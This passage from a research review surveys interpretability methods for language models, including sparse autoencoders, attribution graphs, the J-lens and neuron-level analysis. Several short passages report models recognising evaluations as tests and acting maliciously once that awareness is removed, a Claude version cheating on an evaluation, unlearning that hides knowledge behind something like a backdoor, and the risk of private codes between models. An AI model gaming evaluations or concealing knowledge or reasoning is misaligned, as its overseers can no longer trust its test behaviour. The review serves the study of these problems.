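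Some of the heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it into the output. To find out how the heads pick that letter, the researchers compressed their queries and keys to three dimensions, and the heads worked just as well on ordinary questions. The researchers guessed that these dimensions stand for an item's place in a list, such as "second". If so, the compressed heads should also work when the options have random labels such as O, E, B and P. With those labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, so the guess was at best partly right.

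The circuit also covers very little of the task. Lieberum and colleagues used six subjects in which Chinchilla did well, and did not study how the model knows the answer or look inside the MLPs. People still had to sort the heads by their attention patterns and guess what each head did. The study showed that patching is computationally feasible at this size, but made less progress on the other three kinds of scaling.

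### Dictionaries with millions of features

Sparse autoencoders seemed likely to save some of this labour, because researchers can train a dictionary once and then use it on any prompt. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

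Some features were abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to images of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others corresponded to steps in the model's reasoning. Given "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the model should answer "Sacramento". Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five whose removal most weakened that answer. They ranked only 97th and 70th by strength of activation, so someone who looked only at the most active features would have missed them. The researchers admitted they had somewhat cherry-picked this example.

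Like other feature labels, these names describe weak activations poorly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active mostly on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws to plan the largest run. The compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. They tried many combinations of the two at small scale and found that the lowest achievable loss fell as a power law of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by about the same factor. The best numbers of features and steps also followed power laws, so the researchers could estimate both for larger amounts of compute.

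A month later, OpenAI researchers described an autoencoder for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). They replaced the usual penalty on active features with a simpler rule, TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. They also found ways to prevent most "dead" features, those that stayed inactive for ten million tokens. The last column below is the size of each dictionary minus its dead features.

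| Model | Features in dictionary | Dead | Working features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Even the largest dictionary for Claude was far from complete. Templeton and colleagues thought it was probably orders of magnitude too small to include every feature in that one layer. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

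### The error that remains

Gao and colleagues measured the reconstruction error on a scale where 1 is no better than always predicting the average activation. For n features, of which k are active at a time, they fitted this formula to their GPT-4 autoencoders:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term does not contain n, so adding features cannot reduce it. With k = 32, the formula simplifies to about

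error = 1.49 · n^(−0.163) + 0.20

which gives the following values. The last row is an extrapolation far beyond the dictionaries they trained.

| Features | Error that more features could remove | Error that stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 17 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The last step takes an enormous amount of computing. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features, so total computing grows roughly as n^1.65. A hundred times as many features would therefore take about 2,000 times as much computing, and they expected the number of tokens to rise faster at some point. Raising the number of active features, k, to 128 lowers the fixed part of the error only from 0.20 to 0.18.

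Nobody knows exactly what the fixed part consists of. Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise, or structure that the autoencoder cannot represent. Curved features are one candidate. If a model represents the days of the year as points on a circle, no single direction captures them. In toy experiments, larger autoencoders cover such a circle with more features, each narrower, which lowers the error slightly without revealing anything new.

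To find out how much the error matters, researchers can replace the real activations with the reconstructions and let the model carry on. A common score is the share of the loss recovered:

(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The 16-million-feature autoencoder scored 98.2%, measured against a baseline in which the residual stream is set to zero. That baseline ruins the model, so almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the compute needed to train a model with the same loss, which was 10% of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. Passing one layer through the autoencoder therefore cancelled the benefit of the other 90% of the compute, and that benefit must depend partly on information that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

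Gao and colleagues found that, within the GPT-4 family, a larger model needed a larger dictionary to reach the same error, and that its error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

### Tracing one answer through Claude

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another on a single prompt.

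1. Train a replacement for the MLPs. A cross-layer transcoder is a network of sparse features that learns to predict the MLPs' outputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.
2. Correct it for the prompt. As in Marks and colleagues' feature circuits, error nodes supply whatever the replacement gets wrong. Attention weights keep the values they had in the original model.
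3. Calculate the edges. With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation times a weight. The effects coming into a feature add up to its total input.
4. Prune. Keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
5. Group the remaining features by meaning, then test the account by changing features in the original model.

Pruning has to take indirect influence into account. The researchers make all edge weights positive and scale them so that those coming into each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of weights, A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on, so the total influence is

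B = A + A² + A³ + …

Keeping only the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In the graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

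Lindsey and colleagues also studied a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. Suppressing them there changed the ending, but suppressing them at other positions had no effect. This is good evidence that the model had picked a rhyme in advance, which is more complicated than choosing a letter or a name. They found such features in about half of the poems they tried.

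By their own rough judgement, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

One reason for the failures is that the method copies attention weights from the original model without explaining them. When Claude answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to features active on option B but didn't show why the model attended to that option. Lieberum and colleagues' older method had at least found the heads that attend to the chosen option in Chinchilla.

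Error nodes are another problem. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled text, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had triggered the refusal. Someone trying to get around a model's safeguards may well write unusual text like this, so the method could fail where it would be most useful.

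Without error nodes, the replacement is much less accurate. On a small 18-layer model, a transcoder with ten million features predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers had excluded prompts on which the original was very confident. On Haiku, the 30-million-feature transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%, compared with 11.5% for the best transcoder on the small model.

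A replacement can also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original's. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the replacement and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences then grew from layer to layer, and replacements with larger dictionaries matched the original slightly less well. A larger dictionary can therefore reproduce the activations more accurately without being a better model of what causes them.

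In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger argued that this kind of problem is to be expected. Researchers train sparse autoencoders only on the activations a model produces on ordinary text, which Geiger compared to doing science without experiments. Geiger wants researchers to train on the results of interventions too, since these are easy to generate. The mismatch that Ameisen and colleagues measured supports the criticism, but Geiger's alternative had so far worked only in a very simple setting.

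Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, but researchers can then reuse it for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training would take 210 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a two-billion-parameter model, and 3,844 hours for a nine-billion-parameter model with a larger dictionary. They noted that ordinary MLP neurons could replace transcoders, and other researchers have since debated this option.

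Each additional prompt takes more human work, and even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers tried to group features automatically, but no method could make all the distinctions they needed. They also generally found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones. Larger dictionaries add to the work because they split concepts into narrower features. For example, the researchers wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each graph also explains only one token, so a full account of a 500-token answer would take 500 graphs.

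Other groups can now do this work too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of open models, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath described replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Training a model with fewer connections

Researchers can also train a model so that its circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers trained language models on Python code while forcing nearly all weights to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

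The researchers wrote a set of simple tasks and pruned the model for each one, replacing the removed parts with their average values. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. In one task, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. A person can follow every connection in this circuit, which was not true of the circuits in GPT-2 or Chinchilla.

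However, the OpenAI team estimated that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability. They also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For now, the approach produces small models that are almost fully explained, but it can't explain the large models that people use. The team tried connecting sparse models to ordinary ones to help explain them, but the results were preliminary.

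### Reading activations as words

Translating activations into words takes fewer resources than tracing the computation. The logit lens does this translation, but it often produces nonsense in early layers, where the model may represent things differently than in later layers.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this difference. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how small changes to the residual stream at one layer affect the stream at the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens then gives

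softmax(U · norm(J h))

where U is the model's usual final matrix, "norm" is its rescaling step and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, averaged over many contexts. On a single prompt, the result would also depend on how the model happened to be using the information there.

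For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". It simply counted to five, but the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. It also showed "thoughts" and "consciousness".

The J-lens takes little computing or labour. Researchers fit it once per model, and people can read its output without labelling features. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the computing needed to run it, found that monitoring a model as it generates text takes almost no extra computing if the monitor checks only a small set of words.

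But the lens covers only a small part of the computation. Its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, the basic version can show only concepts that fit in a single token, and most of the model's features lie outside the space it describes. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses an example in which researchers altered Claude's representation of the language of a Spanish passage. Claude's answer to a question changed to "Victor Hugo", a French author, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish. Claude evidently had another representation of the language that the intervention did not affect.

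An attempt to reproduce the method on older models failed. *J-Lens*, a report on tests with GPT-2, found that the logit lens did better than the method at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. More data and other adjustments did not change the result. These models are tiny compared with Claude, so the lens may still work well on large ones. But the failure casts doubt on the idea that correcting for differences between layers necessarily improves the reading.

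Researchers have already modified the lens. The R-lens changes how the effects are traced back through the network, to make early layers easier to read. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, kept this change and added another. Some positions contribute very noisy measurements to the average, so the new version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and fits a matrix to each:

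J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₘJₘ

Training sets the weights w, mostly by discarding the clusters that give poor readings. In the developers' own tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Anthropic presents this as an early result, like one a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

Other tools produce whole sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert activations from the model they are studying into the oracle's residual stream at placeholder token positions, then ask something like "What is the model trying to do?" The "investigator" in Barez's agenda would work similarly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, who introduced the name in December 2025, trained oracles on several kinds of question with known answers. Training on more varied questions improved the answers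 on new tasks.

An oracle needs no dictionary and can answer questions about complicated behaviour, but it may give a plausible answer that the activations do not support. Researchers can measure how often this happens on questions with known answers, but they most want to use oracles on questions whose answers are unknown.

Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) developed the natural language autoencoder, which does not need known answers. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both models together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it represents the activation as a passage of text instead of a list of active features.

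In the researchers' tests, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the second model need not interpret the text as a person would. The descriptions could work as a private code between the two models, or include plausible details that don't affect the reconstruction. One check is to change a single claim in the description and see whether the reconstructed activation changes the original model's behaviour accordingly.

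### Use on laboratories' own models

Anthropic has used these tools to investigate its commercial models. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspicious search results, the J-lens showed that the model had represented them as a prompt injection, an attempt to hide instructions in the text it was reading. According to a summary on Fast Feed, Anthropic also applied the lens to Claude Opus 4.6, its flagship model of February 2026.

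In safety evaluations, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that did not appear in the model's written output. It sometimes also showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had behaved well before. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it recognises the test. The intervention is stronger evidence for this than the words alone, although removing "fictional" might also affect how the model handles fiction in general.

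A clean reading is much weaker evidence, since the lens misses so much. If "manipulation" does not appear, the model may have no plan to manipulate, or may represent one in a way the lens cannot read.

The same researchers used the lens to develop a training method. If a model reasons with concepts it might later put into words, changing what it would say could change how it reasons. They trained a model to explain relevant ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that directly. After training, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens, and removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement.

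Bleeding Edge AI's *Anthropic Read Claude's Mind to Fix a Production Bug* (2026) reports that Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to catch a version of Claude cheating on an evaluation. Anthropic also reportedly used them to diagnose a fault in the language of Claude's output, which it then fixed in Opus 4.6. To judge how much the autoencoders helped, we would need to know how long engineers would have taken to find the fault from the model's outputs and training data alone.

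## Can large models be read neuron by neuron?

Most neurons in current language models seem to have a function that an agent can describe in a sentence or two, at least when the neurons respond strongly. Researchers disagree about how much these descriptions help explain the model as a whole. Most of the dispute dates from October and November 2026.

Whether large models can be read neuron by neuron matters because the alternatives, sparse autoencoders and transcoders, are separate networks that researchers have to train again for each new model and that copy the original imperfectly. Neurons are already part of the model, so nothing is lost in copying, and an agent can start experimenting as soon as a company releases the weights.

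A neuron in most recent open models is slightly more complicated than one in GPT-2, because it multiplies two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the rescaled residual stream, and g and u are the neuron's weights. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so a negative activation moves the stream in the direction opposite to w. The two signs are the neuron's "poles", and different kinds of input can produce each one.

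### Small circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues had compared autoencoder features with "neurons" on subject–verb agreement, but these "neurons" were really coordinates of the layer outputs and the residual stream. In November 2025, researchers at Transluce repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with real MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that this made the circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from coordinates of the MLP output. The researchers think the likely reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the model's concepts to line up with neurons but not with coordinates of the output.

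Autoencoder features still had a small lead, which disappeared when the researchers changed how they scored each neuron's importance. They held the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the curved part of SiLU at the values these had on the given prompt. Effects then pass through the network in straight lines, and one backward pass gives the score

(activation on the clean prompt − activation on the corrupted prompt) × gradient

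Integrated gradients had needed ten passes. With the new scores, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in a sentence, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to choose the right verb form. The autoencoder circuits were about as small, although they could include error nodes.

The researchers also repeated the Dallas example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by changing those neurons. This is good evidence that neurons are a workable unit for tracing circuits, but it does not show how many of the model's other neurons a person could understand.

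### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, makes the much broader claim that the field misread its most famous evidence. Cammarata helped build the original case against reading models neuron by neuron, first with a 2020 paper on image models and later by starting OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

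The neuron that responds to cats and cars comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Researchers used to study such neurons by generating the images that activated them most. InceptionV1 was trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the generated images and made the neuron look like an animal detector. With better tools, Cammarata found that the neuron responds to V shapes. The Chinese technology site Leiphone reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026) that foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat activate the neuron's positive pole, while round things activate its negative pole.

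The 2020 paper also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. The "dog" neurons apparently detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, and the cars in many photographs fit that description.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

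This explanation is risky because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. The hypothesis needs to make a prediction that could turn out false, for example that each new response a neuron gains during training is closely related to one it already has. Cammarata has watched neurons develop and says the pattern holds everywhere, but presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

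A more demanding test shrank one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of room, each of the ten neurons should have responded to a mix of them. Instead, each responded to a recognisable but broader group of related features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each responded to a different angle. This is evidence against arbitrary packing in that layer, though perhaps weaker than it seems. In the toy model of superposition, the network stored more overlapping features when each occurred more rarely, and curves occur in nearly every photograph. A language model has to store a huge number of rare facts, so it may still pack unrelated features together.

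Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of the poles had a single main job, sometimes with minor extensions, around 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were still unexplained. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tools, the models and the definition of success all changed in between.

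The 90% figure also depends on the weakest activation the auditor counts. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has more functions under a lower threshold. The software had listed "unrelated" functions for the same neuron, but most of them turned out to be predicting the word "boat". It missed this because it only looked at the text before each activation. Cammarata warns against relying too much on the number and included it partly because early readers wanted one.

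### Goodfire's measurements

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report the experiments in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

They first tested whether a reader can ignore weak activations. On every forward pass, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, was 2.9% higher than the intact model's. That increase is small given how much was removed, which justifies concentrating on strong activations when describing a neuron. But an average over ordinary text could hide larger damage to rare abilities. A small change in loss can also correspond to a lot of training, as it did for the GPT-4 autoencoder.

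Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons drove it each time it activated and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped similar traces into "modes". Two passages belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way, even if they look unrelated. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

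Finally, they had agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in several ways.

| Test | What the test involves | Point of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | a judge model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron fires in a passage | random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation | a model predicts the activation on each token from the description, and the predictions stand in for the ablated neuron | the most damage that restoration could undo | 73% of that damage undone |
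| Writing | a model uses the description to write text that activates the neuron | the strongest activation in 10 billion tokens of text | stronger than any of them |

The detection result is the least impressive because random text makes this test easy, as it does for other feature labels. Testing on passages about Utah, or on passages about Colorado that don't activate the neuron, would show whether the description is precise.

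The simulation test is harder to pass. OpenAI's correlation score for GPT-2 XL gave no special weight to the mistakes that affect the model's output. Tigges and colleagues measure the effect on the model directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and that the best possible restoration would undo 0.008 of this. A description that undoes 0.0058 then scores

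0.0058 / 0.008 = 73%

although it has undone only 58% of the total damage. The figure also applies to strong activations, where descriptions work best.

### What a neuron adds to the model's output

A neuron always adds the same vector w, or its reverse, so researchers can try to interpret that vector instead of collecting the texts that activate the neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They used the J-lens, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to output.

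One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the output "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Transluce's published label for the neuron, which an explainer model wrote from text that activates it, does not mention the name.

In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not confirm Cammarata's 90% figure, which covers everything a neuron does, because the John neuron passes the same test even though its triggers are unrelated. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a reader could use one vocabulary for most layers.

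In tests of factual knowledge, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. The knowledge is therefore spread out, but most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact. An investigator could not tell from a single neuron that a model knows something, but might be able to tell from a group of them.

Reading a neuron from its output vector assumes that the vector means the same thing wherever it appears. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but steered towards an unrelated one when added together. A neuron also adds its vector at varying strengths, and always alongside the outputs of many other neurons, so its effect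 could change in the same ways. Hewitt searched for these vectors, so the results don't show how often neurons behave this way.

### Larger models use more neurons for each token

Goodfire's 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how the result changes with model size, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study let each model's loss rise by 2.9%, as Goodfire had, and measured how many neurons the model had to keep.

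In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons:

smallest: about 37,000 neurons × 37.9% = 14,000 per token

largest: about 1,330,000 neurons × 21.5% = 286,000 per token

The number needed therefore rose about 20-fold. The other families of ordinary (dense) models, which have no router, show the same pattern over narrower ranges.

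| Family | Smallest and largest model | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

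The falling shares are expected, since *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, had already found that representations become sparser with scale on average. The rising numbers are more of a problem for reading a model neuron by neuron. Labelling every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would be affordable, at about $61,000 based on the $0.046 per neuron that Transluce paid. But following a single prediction could involve 286,000 labelled neurons and the connections among them.

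Transluce's circuit of 200 neurons is consistent with this because it explains only one choice, such as "is" or "are", while every neuron outside the circuit stays at its average value. The 286,000 neurons have to preserve the model's predictions for all kinds of ordinary text. A few hundred neurons may be enough to answer a narrow question, but explaining everything the model was doing on that token would require most of the rest.

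The study also qualifies Goodfire's own figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer, and left alone a "shared" expert that processes every token. If that expert has 512 neurons per layer, the share they kept was really

(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 18%

which matches the study's count. Ranking all the neurons together instead would bring the share down to 12% for the same rise in loss, which is still more than the 7.8% that the original figure implies.

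Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons fire most strongly on few distinct tokens, but the router has already sorted the tokens that reach them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens instead of the router. The study does not include this check for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

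### Superposition could be somewhere else

Even if neurons are as readable as Goodfire believes, features may still overlap in other parts of the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this overlap. The residual stream has to carry information for all later layers in a limited number of dimensions, which strongly favors compression. Compressing the neurons would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the compression saved. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read what each neuron adds to the stream but would still have trouble separating the features in the stream.

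Polysemanticity also differs from superposition. *suerposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary in which Neel Nanda explains that overlapping features imply polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without any overlap. The features might be perfectly separate directions that don't line up with neurons. Reinterpreting the cat-and-car neuron therefore removes a piece of evidence for superposition but doesn't show that superposition never happens.

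*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image classifier, neurons were less complete and harder to understand than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. However, Cammarata reports that later improvements in architecture made neurons easier to interpret as a side effect. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were interpretable, but 99–100% were after ordinary architectural fixes that left the model's size and training data unchanged.

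### Would readable neurons explain behaviour?

Several prominent researchers doubted that Cammarata's essay changed much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the field's prospects.

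The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing whether to acquire Goodfire or partner with it.

Potts's criticism applies better to the essay than to the papers that followed it, which contain experiments that could have failed. Hilton's 0.01% is hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure a share of understanding, but it and Cammarata's 90% could both be true. Wang and colleagues knew that the Name Mover Heads copy names, but they could not tell from this why the heads copied "Mary" rather than another name. These heads are not MLP neurons, so a complete set of neuron labels would leave out how attention moves information between positions. The labels would not show how thousands of neurons combine over a long answer either, and Cammarata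 also treats the importance of combinations as an open question.

The results could also depend on the text, as labels did for Bolukbasi and colleagues. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that researchers need interpretability most for unfamiliar situations, and asks what text Goodfire used. The post suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, strings that make models malfunction, system prompts, attempts to defeat safeguards, and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt. It also proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, which average accuracy against random text does not measure.

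*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that neurons can be used to detect and steer whole behaviours. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple search to choose neurons by what activates them and what they output. Without further training, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. A company that already has labelled examples would therefore gain little for detection, but neurons could be useful for problems where nobody has collected examples yet.

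Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in models before and after "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. A model that answers cybersecurity questions badly after unlearning might have lost the knowledge or might only have stopped using it. They found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge behind something like a backdoor. The model's poor answers alone would not have shown this. But the comparison was easier than most safety investigations because they had the original model and knew which knowledge to look for.

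## How can anyone check that a claimed circuit is right?

Researchers can test whether a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, but the result depends on how they switch off the rest of the model, and many different circuits can pass the same test. Both problems arise whether the circuit consists of heads, features or neurons.

### Three criteria and a score

The usual criteria are the three that Wang and colleagues applied to their indirect object circuit. To define them, let F be the average score on the task, such as the logit difference, M the whole model, and C the circuit with everything else ablated.

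- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: for every set K of parts of the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K such that F(C without K) clearly differs from F(C without K and v).

Completeness and minimality both require a search through sets of parts, so researchers rely mostly on faithfulness. They often rescale it as

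f = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where ∅ is the model with everything ablated. As before, 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

Faithfulness scores can fall well outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. The score of 3.48 probably means that the circuit left out features that suppress the answer. As the researchers included more features, the scores slowly but unevenly approached 1.

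### How the ablation changes the verdict

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's logit difference is b × (s + c). Some heads find the right name and contribute s = 4 on one prompt. Another component contributes c = 1 on that prompt but does harm on some others. A third component detects that a name should come next and switches the others on, so b = 1 on every prompt in the data. The full model's logit difference on the first prompt is 1 × (4 + 1) = 5.

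A researcher believes that the circuit consists only of the heads that contribute s, and ablates everything else in three different ways.

| Replacement values | Circuit alone | Everything ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 × (4 + 0) = 0 | 0 | 0/5 = 0 |
| Averages (b = 1, s = 0, c = 0) | 1 × (4 + 0) = 4 | 0 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
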